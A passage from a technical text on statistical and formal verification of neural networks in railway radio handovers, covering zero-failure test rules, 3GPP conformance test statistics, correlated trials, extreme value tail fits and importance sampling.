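A region of raw input values would mean little to a radio engineer, so Le's team defined theirs by signal-to-noise ratio and phase error. For a ratio of γ decibels, the noise on each received value has a standard deviation of

σ = √(1 / (2 × 10^(γ/10))),

and the region extends three standard deviations either way. Where a typical symbol has strength 1, that is 0.21 at 20 decibels and 0.07 at 30. A phase error of up to 10 degrees can shift a symbol by a further 0.17. Modulation error, the distance between a received symbol and its ideal position, could define a region in the same way, and test equipment already measures it. The resulting guarantee applies to a link of stated quality, which an engineer can compare with the operating conditions in the claim.

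The largest of the three decoders had 143,000 parameters. After ordinary training, the proved limit on its average pixel error was too loose to be useful at any noise level. Retraining the decoder to react less strongly to changes in its input reduced the limit to 0.08 at 30 decibels, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but the limit was still 0.85 at 10 decibels. The retraining also lowered image quality by about 2 decibels. A phase error rotates all the symbols together, and treating it as one shared rotation, rather than a separate error in each symbol, raised the number of proved cases from 19 to 192 out of 350. Each query took about a tenth of a second. In 300 transmissions between two real radios, the worst error was 0.082, against a proved limit of 0.128.

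Three standard deviations cover 99.7 per cent of the noise on one value, but this decoder receives 512 values at once. If the noise on each is independent, all 512 stay inside the region in only about 25 per cent of transmissions (0.9973^512). The proof does not apply to the other 75 per cent, though the decoder may still work well on them. Covering all but 1 in 10,000 transmissions would take about 5.2 standard deviations, and a wider region gives a looser limit. No finite region covers every transmission, because noise of this kind has no maximum.

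Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, argue that worst-case proofs are unsuitable for random noise because one harmful pattern in the region makes the proof fail, even if that pattern almost never occurs. They instead draw noise samples, run them through the network and calculate a safety margin that the output will exceed with a chosen probability. The method works for any noise that engineers can sample, but it lacks the certainty of a proof.

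### Writing down the right answer

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the rule themselves. If they had a complete formula for when to change base stations, they would not need the handover network. Engineers can usually write down only a set of clear-cut cases, and even these need thresholds. Eliyahu and colleagues counted a delay as excellent if it was within 1 per cent of the minimum, a choice they call "fairly ad hoc".

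The image decoder avoids the difficulty because the right output is the image that was sent. But each proof covers all the noise in the region for only one known image, and a receiver in service does not know the image in advance. The usual radio measurements would not reveal every wrong output either. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, warn that systems which transmit meaning rather than exact bits can fail while packet delivery and bit error rates look normal.

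Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems and argue for statistical guarantees instead, partly because they doubt that verification will ever cope with networks of millions or billions of neurons. Le and colleagues, however, report that current tools handle networks with millions of parameters. What a tool can verify depends on the width of the region and the network's training as well as its size, as the 143,000-parameter decoder showed. A handover network with ten inputs could be small enough for size not to matter.

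The claim in the running example still cannot be proved without statistics. Whether a handover interrupts the link for more than a second depends on the new station, the terrain and the radio conditions after the switch, none of which is an output of the network. A proof would need a model of all of them, and would be only as reliable as that model. Whether the system stays within the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 also depends on how often different situations arise, which a query about an input region does not take into account.

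Leaving out frequencies can also be an advantage. An engineer could try to prove that the handover network never selects a station whose signal is too weak to use, or that it always leaves a fading station when a strong neighbour is available. With several linked copies of the network, a solver could also check that steady signals never make the network switch back and forth. Each proof would rule out a class of failures at every speed and in every tunnel within the region. A new timetable that sent more trains through tunnels could invalidate a statistical bound, but these proofs would still hold.

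Conventional software could enforce some of the same rules with run-time checks on the outputs, but it would need another way to choose a station whenever it rejected the network's choice. A proof removes that need by showing that the network never breaks the rule. Neither checks nor proofs help if the measurements are wrong, for example because a faulty antenna reports a strong signal that is not there. The proofs also do not give a failure rate. Unless someone knows what share of all failures they rule out, the team has to test as many handovers as before.

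### Proving around a point and sampling the rest

Proof and sampling can also be combined, with each covering part of the task. A solver can often prove that a network's decision stays the same for every small change to one particular input, a property called local robustness. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods for proving this for all inputs could handle only networks with a few hundred parameters. Such a proof is also impossible in principle for any useful network, because a small change to an input right beside the boundary between "stay" and "switch" can always change the decision.

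Blohm's team therefore ask only about inputs on which the network is confident, and accept a small share of exceptions. They draw a random sample of inputs and record two numbers for each, the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input that changes its decision. Suppose no confident input in the sample has a distance below the required one. If the sample is large enough, then with a chosen level of confidence in the procedure,

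share of confident inputs that are not robust < ε / p,

where p is a lower limit on the proportion of inputs that reach the confidence threshold, and ε is a tolerance that sets the sample size. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.1, fewer than 1 per cent of the confident inputs are fragile. Because the method uses only two numbers per input, the sample size does not depend on how many inputs the network has or how large it is. One sample also serves for every combination of distance and confidence threshold, so engineers can choose the thresholds after seeing the results.

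A single requirement fixed in advance can be checked with simpler arithmetic. A team could take recorded handover situations and ask a solver to prove, for each, that a measurement error of 1 decibel would not change the decision. If all of about 30,000 proofs succeeded, the team would have 95 per cent confidence that such an error could change the decision in fewer than 1 situation in 10,000. At a tenth of a second per proof, the speed Le and colleagues reached on their decoder, the computation would take 50 minutes.

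The calculation requires independent situations that resemble those in service, and consecutive handovers on one journey are hardly independent. Blohm and colleagues extend their guarantee to samples from somewhat different conditions, but only if someone can quantify the difference. The distances must also come from a proof. Many teams use faster programs that only search for a nearby counterexample. These programs can miss the closest one and make a network look more robust than it is. Even a correct distance shows only that the decision is stable. A network that never ordered a handover would be perfectly robust, so the team must still count how often real handovers fail.

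## How many tests a failure target requires

The number of handovers a team must test depends mainly on the failure target. In the running example, the target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 handovers, and the team wants 95 per cent confidence. If every tested handover succeeds, about 30,000 tests are enough. The team needs more tests for each failure it observes, and more again if failures tend to cluster.

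### Tests without a failure

Suppose each handover fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n handovers in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the test must be long enough for this chance to fall to δ when p equals the target. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1/δ) / p.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996. With p = 0.0001, the team needs 29,957 handovers without a failure. Engineers often round 2.996 up to 3 and call the result the rule of three. Under this rule, n trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3/n.

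At 20 handovers an hour and 15 hours a day, a single test train would need 100 days.

The number of handovers required depends far more on the failure target than on the confidence level. A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many handovers. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent increases the number from 30,000 to 46,000, and even 99.999 per cent requires only 115,000.

The rule often rejects networks that meet the target. A network that fails in exactly 1 of 10,000 handovers meets it but has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. A network with a tenth of that failure rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a network would have to fail only about once in 585,000 handovers, a rate 58 times lower than the target. A team that expects its network to be only a few times better than the target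 should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

### When some handovers fail

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for this case in 1934. If k of n handovers fail, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. At any failure rate above the bound, this probability would be below δ. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule. The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when failures are few.

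Take one failure in 30,000 handovers. If m stands for 30,000 × p, the expected number of failures, the equation is very nearly

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05.

The solution is m = 4.74, so the bound is 4.74/30,000, or about 1 in 6,300. The observed rate of 1 in 30,000 is well below the target, but the bound is above it. The same calculation gives how long a test must be to allow a given number of failures. The last column shows how often a network five times better than the target, with 1 failure in 50,000 handovers, would pass each test.

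| Failures | Bound after 30,000 handovers | Handovers needed to show 1 in 10,000 | Chance that the better network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 | 93% |
| 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 105,100 | 98% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 30,000 clean handovers, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400, intending to pass the network if there are no more failures. A network with a failure rate exactly at the target now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The confidence level is therefore 92.4 per cent, not the 95 per cent used in each calculation. Further extensions would lower it again.

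A single failure also adds 17,400 handovers to the required test, which gives the team a strong reason to attribute it to something like a loose antenna cable and exclude it. That explanation may be correct. The rules for excluding a handover should therefore be written before the test, and someone who does not know the outcome should apply them.

Retraining raises a similar problem. If engineers adjust the weights in response to the failure, they have a new network, and its test count starts at zero. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, and the team could then present that one with a clean record. If a team put 20 networks through the zero-failure test and each had a failure rate exactly at the target, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 per cent.

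### How 3GPP tests a phone

*Test Time Optimisation based on statistical approaches* (2003), from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, describes how to stop tests of third-generation phones early. The tester may pass or fail a phone after any result, but each decision has to meet a stricter limit on the risk of error than the test as a whole, because every look at the data is another opportunity to be misled by a lucky run.

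The 5G conformance specification for phones, TS 38.521-4, applies this to a very low error rate. Its annex *G.4 Statistical testing of Performance Requirements with BLER limit* covers receivers that may lose at most 1 in 100,000 blocks, where a block is a unit of data that the receiver either decodes correctly or does not. The test has a confidence level of 99.999 per cent. After every block, the tester compares the number of errors with two limits:

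| Errors so far | Pass on reaching this many blocks | Fail if the errors came within this many blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,074,532 | – |
| 10 | 2,386,297 | 106,667 |
| 100 | 10,728,833 | 5,725,084 |
| 300 | 26,592,652 | 22,027,382 |
| 600 | 49,076,486 | 48,395,644 |

The test continues while the result is between the two limits, which converge and meet after 642 errors. The longest possible test is 52,171,625 blocks, and a phone that gets that far without failing passes.

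The zero-failure rule explains the first number in the table. 3GPP found by simulation that each point on the pass limit needs a confidence of 99.99999 per cent if the whole test is to reach 99.999 per cent. So δ is 10⁻⁷ at each point. The error rate in the formula is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, for a reason explained below, and

n = ln(10⁷) / (1.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 16.118 / 0.000015 ≈ 1,074,540.

Using ln(1 − p) instead of the approximation −p gives 1,074,532 blocks, the figure in the table. A fixed test with no early decisions and no errors allowed would need only about 767,500. A phone that makes no errors therefore needs 40 per cent more blocks to pass a test that can decide at any time, but a phone with a few errors can continue that test instead of failing.

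These numbers are practical because blocks are short. 3GPP's *Annex A (normative): Measurement channels* specifies a test signal with 19 blocks every 20 milliseconds, or 950 a second. A perfect phone passes in 19 minutes, and the longest test takes about 15 hours. A phone exactly at the specified error rate would typically pass after about 14 million blocks, or four hours. By contrast, a single test train would need almost ten years to make 1,074,532 handovers.

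The figures come from Release 17 of the specification. Since January 2024, the Release 17 document has done little more than refer readers to Release 18, and its annexes are marked "void" in ETSI's *5G; NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification; Radio transmission and reception* (2024). 3GPP still has the specification under change control, and its record, *NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification; Radio transmission and reception* (2018), lists a new upload in April 2025. A safety case that cites a conformance result should therefore give the versions of both the test and the phone.

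### What a pass shows

The specified error rate is 10⁻⁵, but passing the test shows only that a phone's error rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Some gap is unavoidable because no finite test can reliably distinguish a phone exactly at the limit from one slightly beyond it. 3GPP therefore defines a "bad" device as one whose error rate is 1.5 times the specified rate, and designs the test to distinguish it from a device that just meets the specification. Each of these two devices has a 0.001 per cent chance of getting the wrong verdict.

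Sources differ in how they name these two errors. Textbooks on quality control usually call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. 3GPP's *G.7 Theory to derive the numbers in Table G.2.4-1 (Informative)*, which explains the same method for 4G phones, reverses this pairing by using "supplier risk" for the decision to pass a device and "customer risk" for the decision to fail one. Anyone who reads "customer risk 0.001 per cent" in a test report should therefore check which error it refers to.

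A phone whose error rate falls between the two rates may pass or fail. The limits meet at about 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, and a phone near that rate has roughly an even chance of passing. One that loses 20 per cent more blocks than the specification allows will probably pass. Narrowing the gap from a factor of 1.5 to 1.1 would require about 20 times as many blocks.

This is a sensible compromise for phones, because bad luck in a test should not stop a product launch and a slightly weak receiver harms nobody. In some tests, 3GPP goes further by relaxing the requirement by as much as the measurement uncertainty, under the principle "Never fail a good DUT" (device under test). A borderline bad phone is then more likely to pass than a borderline good one is to fail. In a safety argument, rejecting a bad component usually matters more than passing a good one. An engineer who needs an error rate of 10⁻⁵ should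 either put 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ into the fault tree or ask for a test with a specified rate of 0.67 × 10⁻⁵.

Test time also influences the choice of confidence level. When 3GPP's members discussed a test of how phones report channel quality, Huawei suggested lowering the confidence to about 99 per cent, and Ericsson proposed going "down to 99%" to save time, according to 3GPP's summary of the contributions. By the zero-failure rule, going from 99.999 to 99 per cent shortens a clean test by 60 per cent. The 99.999 per cent in the block-error test is thus a level that was practical at 950 blocks a second, and it has no direct connection with the harm a lost block might do.

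### Targets too low to test

Safety standards usually state failure rates per hour, and an hour of operation takes an hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so the zero-failure rule becomes t = ln(1/δ)/λ. At 95 per cent confidence:

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 systems running non-stop |
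|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (the SIL 4 ceiling) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Civil aviation uses the last figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, for failures that could destroy an aircraft. Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot establish such a rate for software: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

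Butler and Finelli also considered using two programs, so that an accident would require both to fail in the same hour, but this does not avoid the testing problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that can be tested, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. There is also evidence against independence. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings would share any gaps in those recordings, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent.

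Littlewood and Strigini asked what a rational observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible. After t failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

With s = t, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer can reach 10⁻⁹ from a feasible test only by being almost convinced of it beforehand, so the confidence comes mainly from that earlier belief. Littlewood and Strigini examined other possible sources of that belief, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, and found none strong enough to support such a figure.

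A large fleet eventually collects hundreds of millions of operating hours, but only after approval, with passengers on board. If the software changes during that time, the hours are also split among several different systems.

For this reason, the running example assigns the integrity claim to the safety layer and gives the handover network a failure target that testing can verify. Where a design cannot do this, engineers have to combine testing with further assumptions, for example by deliberately simulating rare failures.

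### Handovers that fail together

All the calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but radio trials rarely are. Fading, the rise and fall of a signal as its reflected copies reinforce or cancel one another, affects many consecutive blocks in the same way. 3GPP's *C.1 Statistical testing of receiver BER/BLER performance*, which covers third-generation base stations, assumes independent errors but adds a minimum test time to compensate for the memory of a fading channel, which disturbs this assumption.

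That minimum can be hundreds of times longer than the statistics alone would require. In one common 5G test, a phone must achieve 70 per cent of its maximum data rate. Under 3GPP's *G.1 Statistical testing of Performance Requirements with throughput*, the phone passes if at most 66 of 184 blocks fail, which would be enough for 95 per cent confidence if blocks were independent. But 184 blocks last about a fifth of a second. On a slowly fading channel, typical of a phone at walking pace, the signal stays roughly constant for about 40 milliseconds at a time, so the test samples only four or five channel states. The signal might be in a dip for the whole test, or the test might miss the dips entirely.

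3GPP sets the minimum time by simulation. It follows the measured data rate as the test goes on and notes when the rate last leaves a narrow band around its final value. The faster the channel changes, the sooner this happens:

| Channel | Rate of change (maximum Doppler shift) | Minimum number of one-millisecond subframes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fading | 10 Hz | 75,000 |
| Moderate fading | 100 Hz | 20,000 |
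| Fast fading | 400 Hz | 10,000 |
| High-speed train | 750 Hz | 6,000 |

For most of these tests, the minimum time determines how long the test lasts. Likewise, in the 4G specification's *G.4 Statistical testing of Performance Requirements with probability of misdetection* (3GPP), the minimum time for every demodulation test exceeds the longest test needed for statistical reasons.

The 3GPP test for a loss of 1 block in 100,000 avoids the difficulty by leaving out fading. It uses a static channel, where the only disturbance is steady random noise and errors are close to independent. In slow fading, the specification sets a test for a loss of 1 block in 100, and provisionally requires 200,000 subframes instead of the 13,135 samples that are statistically necessary. If test time grew in proportion, testing for 1 in 100,000 in slow fading would take more than two days per phone. A certifying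 body that sees "99.999 per cent reliable" in a conformance report should therefore ask which channel was tested, because the channel to a train in a cutting is not static.

Survey statisticians use a simple formula for trials that come in groups. If n trials fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group, the trials are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

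independent ones. Suppose the 30,000 handovers come from 1,000 journeys with 30 handovers each. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9 and the effective sample is about 7,700. The rule of three then supports only 1 failure in about 2,600 handovers. If the correlation were 1, so that a journey went either entirely well or entirely badly, only the 1,000 journeys would count and the bound would be 1 in 330. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, but it shows how quickly a modest correlation uses up a large sample.

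The team cannot estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They can instead measure something that varies from one handover to the next, such as the longest gap between valid packets. If long gaps tend to occur on the same journeys, failures probably would too.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the tested handovers cover the conditions trains will meet in service. A fleet of 100 trains makes 30,000 handovers in one day, the same number as a single train in 100 days. Suppose heavy snow falls on 1 day in 100, and the network fails in a tenth of its handovers on snowy days. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. The one-day fleet test has a 99 per cent chance of missing the snow. The 100-day test has a 37 per cent chance of missing it if snowy days are scattered at random, and is certain to miss it if all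 100 days fall in summer. Repeatedly passing the same base stations does no harm here, because the claim covers only the stated line and trains in service will pass the same ones.

The safest course is to choose the largest unit within which failures could plausibly cluster, perhaps a day or a journey, and apply the zero-failure rule to that unit. This can require a very long testing period. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur on fewer than 1 day in 100 takes 300 days without a failure, however many trains run each day.

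### Tests on a fixed channel model

A channel emulator produces the standardised fading and noise in a conformance test. It sits between the transmitter and the phone and distorts the signal according to a published channel model. TDLC300-100, for example, is a pattern of reflections with a delay spread of 300 nanoseconds and a maximum Doppler shift of 100 hertz. The 5G specification has several such models, including some for high-speed trains.

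A test's bound applies only to the channel tested, however long the test runs. Testing a million blocks leaves almost no uncertainty about the error rate on TDLC300-100 but adds no information about how the receiver would perform in a tunnel. This is true of both conventional and learned receivers, but with a conventional receiver engineers have a reason beyond the test to expect similar results elsewhere. Its designers derived it from a model of how reflections distort a signal, and they know the conditions under which it stops working, such as when echoes are delayed by more than the guard interval between symbols. Within those limits, performance usually changes gradually as the channel changes, so a few well-chosen test channels can represent many others.

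A learned receiver offers much less support for that step. Its behaviour between the test channels depends on its training data, and the recipes for those channels are public, so a developer can generate unlimited training examples from the same channels the laboratory will use. This need not be dishonest, since the recipes are the obvious source of training data. But the network may learn features of the recipe, such as its fixed pattern of delays, that no real place shares. It would then pass with an excellent score and perform worse than a conventional receiver on an ordinary street. The difference between the two kinds of receiver is one of degree, because manufacturers also tune conventional receivers to the conformance tests, and a network built by deep unfolding keeps much of the structure that makes a conventional receiver predictable.

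Test conditions can differ from those in the field in operating point as well as channel. According to a company's submission to 3GPP, certain current receiver requirements apply at a block error rate of about 30 per cent, while networks typically run at 10 per cent. Engineers know roughly how a conventional receiver's errors fall as the signal improves, so they can infer its performance at one operating point from its performance at the other. A learned receiver's errors may level off instead, if it fails on some inputs however strong the signal is. A contribution to 3GPP's work on 6G suggests test equipment that reacts to the phone during the test, which would bring the conditions closer to those in the field. Tests specifically for AI features are also in preparation.

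These receiver tests are even less informative about the handover network. They measure how well a phone decodes blocks from one station and don't involve a decision about switching to another. A phone could pass all of them and still switch stations two seconds late.

A team can get more from an emulator by varying the channel and treating each channel as one trial. It would define a broad family of conditions, with ranges for speed, delay spread, signal strength, tunnel length and base station spacing. It would draw conditions at random, keep them from the developers, and run enough handovers in each to judge whether the network copes. If the network coped with all of 3,000 such conditions, the team could use the zero-failure rule to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it copes with at least 999 in 1,000 conditions in the family. To turn that into a failure rate for the railway, the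 team would have to draw each condition as often as it occurs on the line, and it can learn those frequencies only by measuring there.

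## Estimating failure rates too small to test directly

A single test train needs 100 days to collect the 30,000 failure-free handovers that the zero-failure rule requires in the running example. For a target of 1 failure in a million handovers, it would need 27 years. The rule requires so many handovers partly because it uses only whether each one failed. Extreme value theory also uses how close each handover came to failing. Importance sampling concentrates simulated tests on dangerous cases, and conservative Bayesian inference includes evidence gathered before the test. All three methods rely on assumptions that the test data cannot fully confirm.

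### Extrapolating from near misses

A handover that leaves the train without a valid packet for 0.9 seconds counts as a success, and so does one with a gap of 0.05 seconds. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a flood larger than any on record, and they use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Its central result is that, for a wide class of quantities, the values above a high enough threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If X is the longest gap in a handover and u is the threshold,

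P(X > x) = ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ζ is the share of handovers whose gap exceeds the threshold, σ sets how quickly longer gaps become rarer, and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The curve is exponential when ξ is zero, and gaps have a maximum length when ξ is negative.

Suppose the team has recorded 10,000 handovers, none with a gap above one second. In 500 of them the gap exceeded 0.2 seconds, so ζ is 0.05, and the fit gives σ = 0.08 seconds and ξ = 0.1. One second lies 0.8 seconds above the threshold, which is ten times σ, so

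P(X > 1 s) = 0.05 × (1 + 0.1 × 10)^(−10) = 0.05 × 2^(−10) ≈ 0.000049,

or about 1 in 20,000. That is twice as good as the target, from a third of the handovers. But the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape parameter ξ | Handovers with a gap above one second |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | none |
| −0.05 | 1 in 21 million |
| 0 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.15 | 1 in 9,000 |
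| 0.2 | 1 in 4,900 |

With 500 gaps above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, so the data are compatible with values from 0 to 0.2. The table overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because a fit with a larger ξ usually has a smaller σ. A standard approximation that lets both parameters vary gives an upper bound of about 1 in 5,800 at 95 per cent confidence, which misses the target. The zero-failure rule would give 1 in 3,300 from the same recordings, so the tail fit improves the bound by less than a factor of two. If the fitted ξ had been 0, the bound would have been about 1 in 21,000. The method saves a lot of testing when the probability of a gap falls quickly with its length, but the team cannot know in advance whether it does.

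### Tail fits on radio channels

Mehrnia and Coleri (2020), in *Wireless Channel Modeling based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications*, fitted such a tail to the weakest moments of a radio signal. They mounted two 60 GHz antennas in the engine compartment of a Fiat Linea and took about a million samples in 30 minutes, with the car standing, climbing a ramp and driving. Weak samples come in runs, so they grouped neighbouring ones into clusters and kept only the weakest sample of each. The threshold had to be low enough to exclude ordinary samples but high enough to leave enough samples to fit. They chose −19 dBm and obtained a shape parameter of 0.108.

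By their criterion, 200,000 samples were enough, about 700,000 fewer than they had for the comparison. The criterion checks whether estimates from resampled data follow a bell curve, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is correct. The fit also had a lower root-mean-square error than two conventional models extrapolated from more ordinary samples, by 0.01 and 0.000194. However, ultra-reliable communication aims for packet error rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. A million samples contain about ten events at 10⁻⁵ and probably none at 10⁻⁹, too few to check the fitted curve where it matters most. *Extreme Value Theory Based Rate Selection for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2024) reports that a Pareto tail kept outages within targets of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ in both groups of data it examined.

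The alternative of assuming a textbook model can go badly wrong. Angjelichinoski, Trillingsgaard and Popovski (2018), in *A Statistical Learning Approach to Ultra-Reliable Low Latency Communication*, analysed a transmitter that measures its channel and then picks the fastest data rate it can use with a given outage probability ε. Suppose it assumes Rayleigh fading, the standard model for a signal made up only of scattered reflections, while the channel really follows the more general Nakagami model with parameter m. The outage probability is then roughly

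mᵐ × εᵐ / Γ(m + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For m = 0.5 and a target of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 0.008, or 1 in 125. More measurements do not help, because the error lies in the model. With a strong direct path the same assumption errs on the safe side and makes the link needlessly slow.

Without any assumptions about the channel, a transmitter needs about 1/ε measurements, here 10,000, and almost ten times as many to give confidence that it will meet the target. As a compromise, Angjelichinoski's team fitted a power-law curve to the weakest 1 per cent of samples. This method can start from 200 measurements, though its estimates are biased until there are about 1,000. In simulations with a million measurements, it still missed the reliability target on some channels, and the team concedes that "no strict statistical guarantees can be derived". They also warn against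 using a best estimate as a bound. If the errors are symmetric, the true outage rate will exceed the target half the time. The 1 in 20,000 in the handover example is such an estimate.

A fitted tail also describes only one device in one place. In *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026), a modem had much more variable delays than a smartphone at the same distance from the base station. Echevarría Pérez, Alcaraz López and Alves (2025), in *Extreme Value Theory-enhanced Radio Maps for Handovers in Ultra-reliable Communications*, fit a separate tail at each measured location and use the resulting map to decide when to switch base stations. They note that moving half a wavelength (17 centimetres at GSM-R's 900 MHz) can change the tail.

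Their model assumes that every handover succeeds once it is triggered, but the team in the running example cannot assume this. A gap of 0.4 seconds may come from a brief fade during a normal switch. If the switch fails altogether, the radio has to search for a network and register again, which can take several seconds. Failed switches come from a different process, so the team cannot estimate how often they happen from a curve fitted to ordinary gaps. A neural network that picks the wrong station for reasons unrelated to fading would add another such process. A tail fit is therefore most credible for failures that are more severe versions of something already in the data, and the team would have to bound the others separately.

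Recent work tries to make the fits more stable or safer. *EVT-Based Generative AI for Tail-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) uses a generative model to add artificial samples to a sparse tail. The added samples may stabilise the fit, but they contain no new measurements of the channel. *Extreme Value Theory-based Distributed Interference Prediction for 6G Industrial Sub-networks* (2025) states that its fitted tail has no theoretical guarantee and corrects it with held-out data, using a distribution-free method described in the next section.

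### Weighting results by condition

Mixing conditions can spoil a tail fit or a failure count. In *CICV5G* (2025), a set of delay measurements between vehicles over 5G, delays averaged about 18 milliseconds in the zones with good coverage, while a rural zone had very long delays and occasional disconnections. Mehrnia and Coleri (2021), in *Non-Stationary Wireless Channel Modeling Approach Based on Extreme Value Theory*, split their recordings by environmental cause and fit one tail to each group. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum,

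failure rate = Σ (share of handovers in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c).

Suppose 1 per cent of handovers take place in tunnels, and the team tests 40,500 handovers on open track and 4,000 in tunnels without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence in both bounds at once, the team can compute each at 97.5 per cent confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.69. The upper bounds on the failure rate are then 1 in 11,000 on open track and 1 in 1,080 in tunnels. Weighted by the share of handovers in each setting, they add up to just under the target of 1 in 10,000.

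Weighting takes 50 per cent more handovers here than the single test of 30,000, but it helps when conditions change. If a new timetable raises the tunnel share to 20 per cent, the team can immediately recalculate the bound, which rises to 1 in 3,900, and can correct this by increasing the tunnel tests to about 27,200. A single pooled test would have included only about 300 tunnel handovers, too few to show much about the failure rate under the new timetable.

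### Making failures common in a simulator

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual cases. The team simulates dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then counts each failure at a reduced weight. If p(x) is how likely case x is in service and q(x) is how likely the team has made it in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

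Suppose a simulated handover fails whenever the signal dips more than 24 decibels below its average during the switch, and the dips follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 decibels. The failure rate is 1 in 32,000. A statistics table gives this answer directly, but a realistic simulator has too many variables for that. Plain simulation would need about 3 million runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the simulation instead draws dips from a bell curve centred on 24 decibels, half the runs fail. To correct for this shift, a failure at exactly 24 decibels counts as e⁻⁸, or 0.00034 of a failure, and deeper dips count for less. About 450 runs give the same accuracy with this method.

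The difficulty is choosing q. The best choice would generate only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that learning it takes many examples of failures. A learned q can also miss some failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where one method tended to miss the third and gave a biased estimate. Such an estimate can look precise because repeated runs that miss the same region give similar results.

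This is a particular worry for neural networks, which may fail in cases that a radio engineer would consider easy. A partial safeguard is to draw, say, a tenth of the cases from the distribution expected in normal operation. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much one overlooked failure can distort the estimate, though a very small failure region may still be missed.

Subset simulation approaches the failure in stages, so the team does not have to choose q. The team might estimate how often a gap exceeds 0.2 seconds, then restart the simulation from those cases to see how many exceed 0.4 seconds, and so on. If each of five stages has a probability of one in ten, the overall probability is 1 in 100,000. The method requires a simulator because a real train cannot be returned to the moment when a handover starts to go wrong.

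### Checking the simulator against the railway

The weights depend on p(x), which comes from the simulator. In the example, if the real dips have a standard deviation of 6.6 decibels rather than the simulated 6, the failure rate rises from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 7,200, and the network misses its target. If the average signal is 1 decibel weaker than simulated, the failure rate doubles. Additional runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct these errors. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples, which removes one approximation, but any such guarantee applies only to the simulated system.

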